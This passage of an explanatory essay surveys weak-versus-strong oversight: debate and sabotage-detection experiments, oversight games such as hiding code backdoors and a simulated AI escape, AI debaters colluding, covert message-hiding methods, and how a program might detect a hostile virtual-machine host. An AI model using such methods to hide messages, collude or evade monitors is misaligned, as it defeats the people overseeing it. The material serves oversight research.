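Developers increasingly rely on AI to do safety research, and a hostile AI could sabotage that research in ways that are hard to notice. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026), Yudelson, Oza and colleagues tested whether debate helps a model judge detect such sabotage. They used Auditing Sabotage Bench, a collection of research code in which some projects are genuine and others contain subtle sabotage. People are bad at telling the two apart. The debates gave the judge little or no benefit over working alone.

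Dividing up the work did seem to help. Yudelson and colleagues ran many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage. This raised the score by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that every sabotaged project looks more suspicious than every genuine one. The increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. The project is still going on.

The judges in this experiment and in Jiang's were models, so the results may not carry over to people. In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate helped people and models about equally, but people were right more often. Researchers use model judges because they are cheap and don't get tired, but such judges may be poor substitutes for the people debate was meant to help.

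### How oversight changes with the gap

Most of these experiments test one or two sizes of gap, but Engels and colleagues studied what happens as the gap grows. Besides the counting game, they had language models play four games that resemble oversight. For each game, they worked out how a model's rating in either role changed with its general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models.

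Debate follows much the same format as above, with a weaker model as the judge. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a working program and another tries to find it. Wargames is a role-play in which a simulated AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it. Each side submits five actions a month for five months, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped.

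From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | How ratings change with general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
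| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs don't | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks one of the two sides at random is right half the time. Wargames has the lowest success rate, even though greater ability didn't help the escaping AI. The AI must therefore have started with a large advantage, perhaps because the narrator found escape stories plausible. Playing the part of an escaping AI in a game is also quite different from a real escape.

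The 10% for Backdoor Code is an extrapolation and doesn't fit the games very well, where even the strongest attackers got their backdoors past the weakest overseers only about half the time. Better models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they didn't hide their backdoors more cleverly. If they improved only because more of their backdoors worked, the improvement should level off once nearly all of them do, and 10% would be too pessimistic. However, the backdoors in the games were short and often obvious to a person, while real attacks can be spread over many files.

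Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should favour the overseer when the two sides are equally able, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than it helps the opponent. Of the four games, debate comes closest to meeting these conditions. But on one of the other sets of questions they tried, more able judges did hardly any better than less able ones.

### More links in the chain

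People could try to cross a wide gap in small steps. A model they trust checks one that is slightly stronger. If that model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system that people actually want to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check has to succeed, so they multiply the chances:

chance for the whole chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

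Each p is the overseer's expected score at that link, calculated with the Elo formula. Extra links make each step smaller, which raises every p, but they also add more factors to the product, each below 1.

An invented game shows both effects. Suppose the overseer's side of the task is easier, which gives it a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. People trust one model and want to use it to oversee another that is 1,000 points more able. With a single link, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. With five links, each opponent is only 200 points more able than its overseer, so each overseer is 400 points ahead.

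| Links | Ability gap per link | Chance at each link | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 500 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 200 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 50 | 96% | 44% |
| 100 | 10 | 97% | 4% |

Five or six links are best here. Adding more links makes each step smaller but hardly helps, because the overseer's lead can never exceed 600 points, so it will always lose at least about 3% of the time. Without the built-in advantage, a chain would not help. At a gap of 400 points, one link would have a 9% chance of success, while two links of 200 points would have a 24% chance each, or 6% together. If the opponents also gain more from ability than the overseers do, as in Backdoor Code, each link is harder than the one before.

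Even 62% is very low for something people might rely on for their safety. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with American rules for other dangerous technologies, which require fewer than one death per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. They also find that success rates in their four games fall further when the system is stronger than in the table.

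The formula treats the links as independent contests, which may be too optimistic. A model that evades an early check becomes an overseer itself and could deliberately approve the next one. Models from the same company may also share weaknesses, just as different Go programs were vulnerable to the same ring attack. A trick that works on one overseer could therefore work on the whole chain.

Developers can also use weak supervision to train a stronger model rather than check it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples of language tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than its teacher because it already knew a lot about the tasks, and the labels mainly showed it what people wanted. When the researchers also rewarded it for trusting its own confident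 answers over the labels, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The simplest version of the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what developers need. GPT-4 also had no reason to resist the training. A model that had a reason to resist could learn which mistakes its teacher makes and make the same ones without being caught.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

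In August 2026, at the AI alignment conference ILIAD III, Irving discussed these methods for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. They also discussed the plans of Resolution, a new organisation where Irving is now chief scientist. *Transcript*, which gustaf (2026) published on LessWrong, begins with the two taking turns to state beliefs and signal how strongly they disagree. Yudkowsky expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signalled strong disagreement.

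Yudkowsky had explained much of this pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Human judges make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learns from their verdicts also learns what fools them. People can't check a plan powerful enough to make the world safe, because they can't foresee all its consequences. Capable enough AIs could understand each other's reasoning and cooperate, so pitting them against each other would stop working.

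Irving argues that people don't have to foresee every consequence if training rewards an AI for pointing out any that its opponent leaves out. His safety case sketch with Hilton and others treats the remaining difficulties as separate research problems. Prover-estimator debate partially solves one of them, and more experiments with people could show how serious the judges' mistakes are. The sketch also covers less than Yudkowsky considers necessary. It is limited to uses where no single mistake would be a disaster, although Irving and colleagues hope to extend it to more dangerous ones.

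The experiments so far give Irving's side some support on persuasion, since human judges seem to benefit from hearing an opponent. They give little reassurance that the AIs won't cooperate with each other. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other. In Jiang's experiment the consultants were free to agree, and the judge accepted almost everything they agreed on, right or wrong. Developers can run two debaters on separate computers and delete any messages between them, but that wouldn't stop the cooperation Yudkowsky has in mind, which requires no messages because two copies of the same model can each predict what the other will do.

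## Encryption against an opponent with more computing power

A weak device can keep a message secret from an opponent with far more computing power, because encrypting a message takes little work and reading it without the key can take an enormous amount. Unlike the judge in a debate, the device doesn't have to understand what its opponent does. It only needs a key that the opponent can't read. A program running on the opponent's computer may not have such a key, because the opponent can read the key from memory.

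### A key as long as the message

The one-time pad is secure even against unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver share a key in advance, which is a list of random letters. The sender adds one key letter to each letter of the message, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and going back to A after Z. Suppose the message is STAY and the key is QCXH. S is 18 and Q is 16, which add up to 34. Subtracting 26 to wrap around the alphabet gives 8, which is I. The full encrypted message is IVXF, and the receiver subtracts the key to get STAY.

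An opponent can try all 456,976 four-letter keys on the intercepted text IVXF, but this gives it every possible four-letter message exactly once. The key QCXH turns IVXF into STAY, the key DKTB turns it into FLEE, and both keys were equally likely. If the opponent thought there was a 70% chance that the message was STAY before intercepting IVXF, it should still think so afterwards.

Ciphers with this property need long keys. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that they need at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an opponent could try them all and rule out every message that never appeared. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte of data must therefore first share a terabyte of random key, for example on a drive that one of them carries to the other. They can use each key only once. If two messages share a key, the opponent can subtract one encrypted message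 from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between two ordinary texts. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had reused keys.

The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. An opponent that correctly guesses that the message is STAY can work out the key and send VNBL instead, which the receiver will read as FLEE. The sender can use some extra key to add a check that will almost certainly catch such changes, however strong the opponent is.

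### One more bit for each doubling

Ordinary encryption uses a short key for any amount of data. The most common cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), takes a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits and often stretches it into a long pad, much as a player of matching pennies can stretch a short random seed. An opponent with unlimited computing power could break this encryption by trying every key, because only one is likely to turn a long encrypted message into sensible text.

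A real opponent has to find that key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An opponent making 10^18 guesses a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average, the search would take half that time.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 10^18 guesses a second | At 10^30 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
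| 56 bits | 0.07 seconds | Less than a trillionth of a second |
| 80 bits | 14 days | About a millionth of a second |
| 128 bits | 10^13 years | 11 years |
| 192 bits | 2 × 10^32 years | 2 × 10^20 years |
| 256 bits | 4 × 10^51 years | 4 × 10^39 years |

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so the weaker agent can offset a doubling of its opponent's speed by adding one bit. If the opponent is a trillion times as fast, 40 extra bits are enough. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES raises the number of rounds used to encrypt each block of data from 10 to 14. The weaker agent then does about 40% more work, while an opponent trying every key does 2^128 times more. A large quantum computer could search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps, but doubling the key length brings the search back up to about 2^128 steps.

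All of this assumes that the opponent has to search blindly. A key with one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with 64 wrong bits, so the opponent can't learn from a failed guess whether it is getting closer. Skill is useless in a blind search, unlike in chess, where a better player examines fewer moves. It becomes useful if the cipher has a hidden pattern that lets the opponent skip most of the keys. Nobody has proved that AES has no such pattern. *The era of mathematical zero days*, a blog post by the encryption company Qrypt, points out that almost no modern cipher except the one-time pad has an unconditional proof of security. People trust AES because experts have attacked it for decades without much success.

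### Agreeing on a key with a stranger

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, found a way for two people who have never met to agree on a shared key, even though an opponent may be listening to everything they send.

1. Alice writes a million puzzles. Each is a note containing a serial number and a random key, which she encrypts so weakly that anyone can open it with about a million guesses.
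2. She sends Bob all the puzzles in random order.
3. Bob picks one at random, opens it and sends back only the serial number.
4. Alice looks up the key that goes with this number, and they use it from then on.

The opponent sees the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle contains it, so it has to open half the puzzles on average, which takes 5 × 10^11 guesses. With n puzzles that take n guesses each, Alice and Bob each do about n steps and the opponent does about n²/2.

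This advantage is only quadratic, so a much faster opponent can overcome it. At 10^18 guesses a second, the opponent gets through a million puzzles in less than a microsecond. To hold out for a year, Alice would have to send about 8 trillion puzzles. If the opponent becomes 100 times as fast, Alice and Bob each have to do 10 times as much work, while someone using an AES key only has to add seven bits to it. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no method that uses encryption only as a black box can give more than a quadratic advantage.

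Public-key encryption gains a much larger advantage from mathematical structure. Anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key can decrypt it. In RSA, the best-known system, introduced in 1977, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. RSA's security depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a mathematical problem takes too long to solve. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* gives a precedent for such an assumption failing. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring method for quantum computers, so RSA will be insecure once someone builds a large enough one.

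An opponent can exploit the structure that makes public-key encryption possible, so RSA keys need to be much longer than AES keys. Experts rate a 3,072-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 128-bit AES key, because the best factoring method skips nearly all the possible primes.

### Faster hardware and better algorithms

Two factoring records in September 2026 give an idea of what hardware can do. An engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis then factored an 896-bit number, after using Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one processor for 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). By the standard formula for the best published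 factoring method, a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work, so a million such processors would need about a million years.

A better algorithm can do far more damage than faster hardware. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review (Birch 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check, so whoever can forge one can impersonate the key's holder. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the effective key length. For HAWK's smallest test version, this cut the work of finding a private key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. An opponent would need computers about 67 million times as fast to get the same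 saving from hardware alone.

HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, which was a candidate for an American standard and not yet in use. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its security, but according to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, this would also have removed many of its advantages over its rivals. Anthropic announced an improved attack on AES at the same time, but it did much less damage. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack covers only 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the opponent.

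Google DeepMind's results of November 2026 are also modest. Working with cryptographers, its AI agents found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old key size that some systems still use. One makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports four billion queries for one forgery and a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs. In a blind search, a cut of that size is equivalent to shortening the key by less than two bits. The operator of a signing system could also refuse to answer billions of queries. And 1024-bit keys were already weak, because by the same factoring formula, breaking one takes only about 30 times as much work as Weis's record.

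The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing of AI's progress in breaking ciphers could hardly be better, because standards bodies are still choosing among new schemes. The mathematical problems behind those schemes will deserve more trust if they survive the attacks. Green allows for two exceptions, which are that AI might undermine all the hard problems, or that we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where ordinary encryption works but public-key encryption is impossible. In that world, strangers trying to agree on a secret key could do little better than Merkle's puzzles.

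### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n true-or-false variables. A solver gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false" and must decide whether any choice of values meets them all. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Cleverer methods were much faster, but in the worst case each extra variable still multiplied their running time by some fixed factor above 1. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method has such a factor. With the new algorithms, the factor approaches 1 as n grows. A simpler refutation followed a month later, which Cook (2026) discusses in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

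Breaking a cipher can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but this doesn't give an opponent a practical attack. Every intermediate bit in the AES calculation needs its own variable, so a search for a 128-bit key becomes a problem with many thousands of variables. A method that is slightly faster than exponential in thousands of variables can still take far longer than trying 2^128 keys. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

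Researchers have since used the refutations to attack problems closer to encryption. Much of the web relies on P-256, an elliptic curve whose points can be added together. A private key is the number of times to add a starting point to itself, and the public key is the resulting point. The best practical attack takes about 2^128 steps. Within weeks, several papers built on the new algorithms to find private keys in less than exponential time, and some people on social media announced that such keys were broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, the engineer 菅野 applied the steps of one of these papers to P-256 and found that a single stage would take far more computation than the existing attack. 菅野 sees no reason to lower the curve's estimated security of 128 bits, but doesn't rule out that a different way of counting could make the method faster.

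The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A guessed key can be checked quickly, so if P equals NP and the solving method is fast in practice, an opponent could find any short key, and the one-time pad would be the main secure cipher left. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't guarantee that encryption is safe, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, and a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

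### An attack on structured lattices

Governments and companies are replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum encryption, which should also withstand quantum computers. Two of the main American standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In ML-KEM, the public key amounts to a long list of equations in secret numbers, with a small random error added to each equation. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra. To keep the keys small, both standards use structured lattices, in which a few rows of numbers repeat in shifted form.

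Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November 2026. In one of them, an unreleased Claude model uses this structure in an attack for quantum computers. Its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the length of the repeating rows. This is slower than any exponential, so for extremely large n the attack is faster than all earlier ones.

However, real keys have short rows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding rows, which the attack handles badly. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers who saw the results in advance, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest standard keys. Earlier attacks take far fewer operations and are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack using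 ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

Cryptographers don't know how far people can improve the attack. CIRG expects improvements soon and leaves open whether any will threaten real keys. Anthropic tried to extend the attack to widely used schemes and failed, but says it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises users to change nothing for now, since a mistake in a rushed change is the greater risk. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA than to run this attack.

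### The warnings of December 2026

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the office of the president's national cyber director issued a joint statement. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." They did not name the systems or the methods.

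The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. As Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, the NSA's guidance lists several unapproved methods to find and remove, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The NSA doesn't claim that anyone has broken these methods. It suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, and leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

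The secret discoveries are apparently separate from the lattice papers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites press reports that unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. According to *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026), the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the findings concerned other algorithms in current use.

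On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will no longer trust certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if their keys use P-256. It gave no technical reason. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is also moving away from P-256. Its cryptographers hadn't learned what the discoveries were, but they assumed there had been a substantial advance in using ordinary computers to attack at least one widely used public-key system. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) reports that they thought well-equipped states might already be able to threaten a few valuable targets.

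Experts disagree about how worried people should be. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare called the news a big deal (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Germany's cybersecurity agency took rumours that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA seriously enough to review them, but Martin (2026) describes the rumours as false in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

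Google recommends 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, a larger curve of the same type as P-256. That would be poor advice if the unpublished attacks worked about as well on larger keys, so the attacks probably reduce the computation needed to break some keys without making it easy. But Google and the NSA may just be falling back on an older list of approved methods.

People outside the companies can't settle this, and a weaker agent would be in the same position against any opponent that keeps its discoveries secret. It can estimate the opponent's hardware from chips and electricity, but these don't reveal an unpublished algorithm. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti explains that experts normally judge a system by the best known attack on it. A much more skilled opponent may know a far better one.

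CIRG mainly advises combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an opponent has to break all of them, and designing systems that can switch schemes quickly. About 70% of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm. If two schemes each had a 5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The true chance is higher, because a single AI that is unusually good at mathematics could find both attacks. People who can meet once would be safer exchanging a 256-bit AES key in person, which removes the need for public-key encryption.

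### Messages that an opponent has already recorded

Switching to a better encryption method protects only future messages, because the sender can't retrieve or re-encrypt traffic that an opponent has already recorded. The opponent can store that traffic and read it once someone finds an attack on the old method or builds a quantum computer able to break it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

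If a hospital replaces its encryption in 2030 and its patients' records have to stay private for 50 years, the old method has to hold until 2080. Many messaging apps use a fresh key for every conversation, which limits the damage when someone steals a key. This doesn't help if an opponent breaks the mathematics used to agree on the keys, because a recording of the conversation includes that exchange.

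Signatures are less urgent to replace, because a forged signature is useless for logging in to a bank, for example, once the bank stops accepting that type. An American executive order of June 2026 has the same priorities, requiring agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. A one-time pad avoids the problem if both sides destroy the key after use, since no later discovery can recover the key.

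### Hiding that anyone is sending

Even a perfect cipher doesn't hide a message's sender, recipient, timing or length. An opponent who sees an employee send encrypted messages to a regulator and then to a lawyer can guess what the messages were about. If an agent's safety depends on staying unnoticed, the opponent may learn more from the existence of a message than it would from the contents.

One remedy is to send a message of the same length every minute, filled with random letters when there is nothing to say. The opponent can no longer tell when anything important happens, but it can still see that the two parties are in contact.

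Hiding the connection itself is harder. A sender can put a message into the least important bits of a photo, where the changes are too small to see. But camera noise has patterns, and an opponent that knows them better than the sender does can spot the altered photos. A stronger system would probably win this contest of skill. The sender can avoid it by using unaltered photos and sharing a secret key with the receiver. The key assigns each photo a 0 or a 1 in a way that looks random to everyone else. To send a 1, the sender takes ordinary photos until one has the value 1, then posts it. This takes two photos per bit on average, and the opponent sees only real photos. The method is very slow, and posting hundreds of photos may look odd.

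A group can also hide which of its members is sending a message. In a method that the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1988, three people sit in a circle, and each pair tosses a coin that the third person can't see. Each person sees two coins and announces whether they are the same or different. Because two people see each coin, the number of "different" announcements is always even. Someone who wants to send a 1 announces the opposite of what they see, which makes the number odd. Everyone then knows that one of the three sent a 1, but the two who didn't send it can't tell which of the others did, and neither can an outsider with unlimited computing power. The coin results have to stay private, and two members who share theirs can work out whether the third sent the 1. The opponent also knows which three people to watch.

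## A program running on a computer its opponent controls

Chaum's method depends on private coins, which a program running on its opponent's computer doesn't have. Engineers call the system that runs a program the host, and the program the guest. The host stores the guest's memory and carries out every step of its calculations, so an opponent who controls the host can read the guest's secrets without breaking any encryption.

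Cloud companies run much of their customers' software in virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. To show what a hostile host could do, King, Chen and colleagues (*SubVirt*, 2006) built programs that install themselves underneath an existing copy of Windows or Linux and move it into a virtual machine without the user noticing. They explain that the lower layer of software controls the upper one because it supplies what the upper layer depends on, such as memory and disks.

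The team needed little code to spy on the guest. To record keystrokes, they changed 60 lines of the host and wrote a 254-line program to pick out passwords. A 24-line script searched the guest's disk for password files and keys. A host can also copy a message just before the guest encrypts it. When the user restarted the computer, the host restarted only the imitation. When the user shut it down, the host put it into a sleep mode that stopped the disks and fans. On some computers, only the power light showed that the computer was still on.

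| The host can | Defence that works elsewhere | Why it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory | A secret key or a private coin toss | The host sees the key, and each toss before the guest uses it |
| Forge its inputs | Comparing independent sources | Every source reaches the guest through the host |
| Set its clock | An offer that expires at a deadline | The guest's clock need never reach the deadline |
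| Pause it | Raising an alarm | The guest can't act until the alarm is useless |
| Copy it | Keeping a strategy secret | The host can practise against the copies |
| Rewind it | A limit on the number of guesses | The record of earlier guesses disappears |
| Delete it | A backup | The host also controls every backup on its own machines |

Reading memory is less useful when the guest is a neural network, because nobody can read its plans directly from billions of numbers. The host can still learn about it by testing copies. Suppose an AI agent is selling a bicycle, and its owner's lowest acceptable price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 64. The host offers $32 to a copy of the agent. If the copy accepts, the lowest acceptable price is $32 or less, and the host offers $16 to a fresh copy. Six copies are enough to find the exact price, which the host then offers in the real negotiation.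 If the agent rejected some acceptable offers at random, the host would just need more copies.

Rewinding a program to an earlier state defeats any limit on attempts. An iPhone can erase itself after ten wrong passcodes. In 2016 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov removed the memory chip from an iPhone 5c and copied it. Restoring the copy after every few wrong guesses reset the count to zero. He estimated that trying all 10,000 four-digit codes this way would take about 40 hours.

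### Can the guest tell where it is?

In principle, a guest that gets all its information from the host can't tell whether it is in a virtual machine. What a program computes depends only on its code and inputs. If the host carries out every instruction correctly and supplies the same inputs a real computer would, at the same points in the program's execution, any test the guest runs gives the same result as on a real computer. In 2006 and 2007, researchers disputed whether a host can do this in practice.

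The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska built Blue Pill, a program that uses features of AMD's processors to move a running copy of Windows into a virtual machine without a restart. *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit* (Rutkowska, 2006) compares it to a modern cipher because it should stay hidden even from people who know how it works. Timing could reveal it, since Blue Pill has to step in when Windows runs certain instructions, which makes them slower. Rutkowska planned to hide the delay by setting back the clock Windows sees, but the prototype couldn't do this yet, and doing so would have required knowing exactly how much time to subtract. A person with a stopwatch could still notice the delay, but Rutkowska presented this as impractical for anyone who had to check 1,000 computers several times a day.

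*Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) argues that practical hosts will always leave traces. Engineers design virtual machines to run software correctly and fast, and a virtual machine can do both without looking like real hardware. One popular product always imitated an Intel motherboard from the 1990s, even when the guest had two AMD processors and far more memory than such a board would have had. The host also uses some of the machine's memory and processor time.

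A host can disguise any one of these traces, but doing so takes time, and the delay is another trace. To get all the timing right, the host would have to simulate the entire machine one clock tick at a time. Garfinkel and colleagues estimate that this would take about 25,000 times as long as running the program normally, so a minute of the guest's work would take about 17 days.

In 2007 three other researchers challenged Rutkowska to prove that nobody could detect Blue Pill (Virus Bulletin, *Challenge Blue Pill*, 2007). Rutkowska accepted with conditions, but the contest never took place. According to the journalist Vaas (2007), Rutkowska had tacitly conceded that the challengers' detector would find the existing version of Blue Pill.

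Garfinkel and colleagues were probably right about the hosts of 2007, but their argument is weaker against a much stronger system. The extra computation needed for an exact simulation matters less if the host's hardware is far faster than the guest expects. An ordinary laptop can already simulate a 1980s home computer tick by tick at full speed. They also leave out hosts that tamper with the guest's detector, because such a host would have to know the detector in advance. King's team had done this to one well-known detector, with 104 lines of code that recognised it and gave it a false answer. A host that could understand unfamiliar code as it arrived might do the same to a new detector.

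A guest that finds traces of a virtual machine also learns little about its host's intentions, since so much harmless software now runs in virtual machines. If it finds none, the host may have carefully hidden them.

### A clock outside the machine

A host can slow every clock inside the computer, but it can't slow the user's wristwatch, an example from King and colleagues. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that almost any contact with the outside world can serve as a clock. If the host slows the guest's clock to hide its own work, that clock falls further behind outside time.

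The host can delay, block or rewrite messages from outside, but digital signatures limit what it can fake. Suppose the guest sends a new random number to a distant timekeeper, which signs the number together with the current time and sends both back. The host can't forge this reply or pass off an old one as new. But the guest needs the timekeeper's public key to check the signature, and the host can replace that key in the guest's memory. The host can also let the guest discover the truth and then restore it to an earlier state, or change the guest's conclusion from "fake" to "real".

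A person with a wristwatch doesn't have this problem, because the host can't edit the person's memory. An outside clock or witness can therefore settle the matter for someone outside the machine, but not for a guest whose host is willing to alter the guest. King and colleagues recommend looking for a hostile host from a layer beneath it, by starting the computer from a safe disc. They advise unplugging the computer first, which a guest can't do, in case the host has faked the shutdown.

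### Checking a compiler with a second one

People who rely on software tools they can't fully inspect have a milder version of the guest's problem. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs.

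Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a second password known only to the attacker. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds another alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both from the source code, and every compiler built from the clean source with the corrupt compiler will still be corrupt.

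David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 how a second compiler can expose the corrupt one. The method, called diverse double-compiling, has three steps.

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler. This produces a working version of the suspect compiler, though its machine code looks different because the second compiler translates differently.
2. Use this new version to translate the same source code again.
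3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The version from step 1 behaves as its source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce the same machine code as an unaltered version of the suspect compiler would when translating itself. If the files match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code. If they differ, someone has to find out why, and a hidden alteration is one possible reason.

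The second compiler can be old and slow and produce clumsy code, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden alteration. A weak tool can therefore check a much more advanced one if the weak tool is independent, just as a separately written proof checker can catch errors in Lean's main kernel. But a guest can't do this check by itself, because its host would run both compilers and report the comparison, so someone has to do it on another computer.

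### Computing on data the host can't read

An owner can also give the host only encrypted data, using homomorphic encryption, which lets the host calculate with the data without decrypting it. Suppose a shop wants a cloud company to add up two days' takings, $20 and $35, without learning either figure. The shop adds a random key to each number, 71 to the first and 48 to the second, and sends the host the last two digits of each result, 91 and 83. The host adds these to get 174 and returns the last two digits, 74. The keys add up to 119, so the shop subtracts the last two digits, 19, from 74 and gets the total of $55.

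This method handles only addition. A method that allows both addition and multiplication can do any calculation, since a computer's logic can be built from adding and multiplying zeros and ones. Craig Gentry found the first such method in 2009. Its encrypted numbers contain small random errors, like the equations in ML-KEM. Each operation makes the errors larger until nobody can recover the number, even with the key. Gentry solved this by giving the host an encrypted copy of the key, which the host uses to run the decryption procedure in encrypted form. This produces a new encryption of the same number with a smaller error, and the host never sees the number or the key.

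Homomorphic encryption is still typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, or more, so people mostly use it for small tasks. It also protects data only if the owner keeps the keys away from the computer doing the work. A program that exists only on its opponent's computer has nowhere safe to keep a key. Without one, it can produce only encrypted decisions, which have no effect until someone else decrypts them.

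The host can still stop the program, rerun it or run a different calculation. An interactive proof could let an owner outside the computer detect a different calculation, but no proof can force the host to keep running the program.

### Programs that people can run but not read

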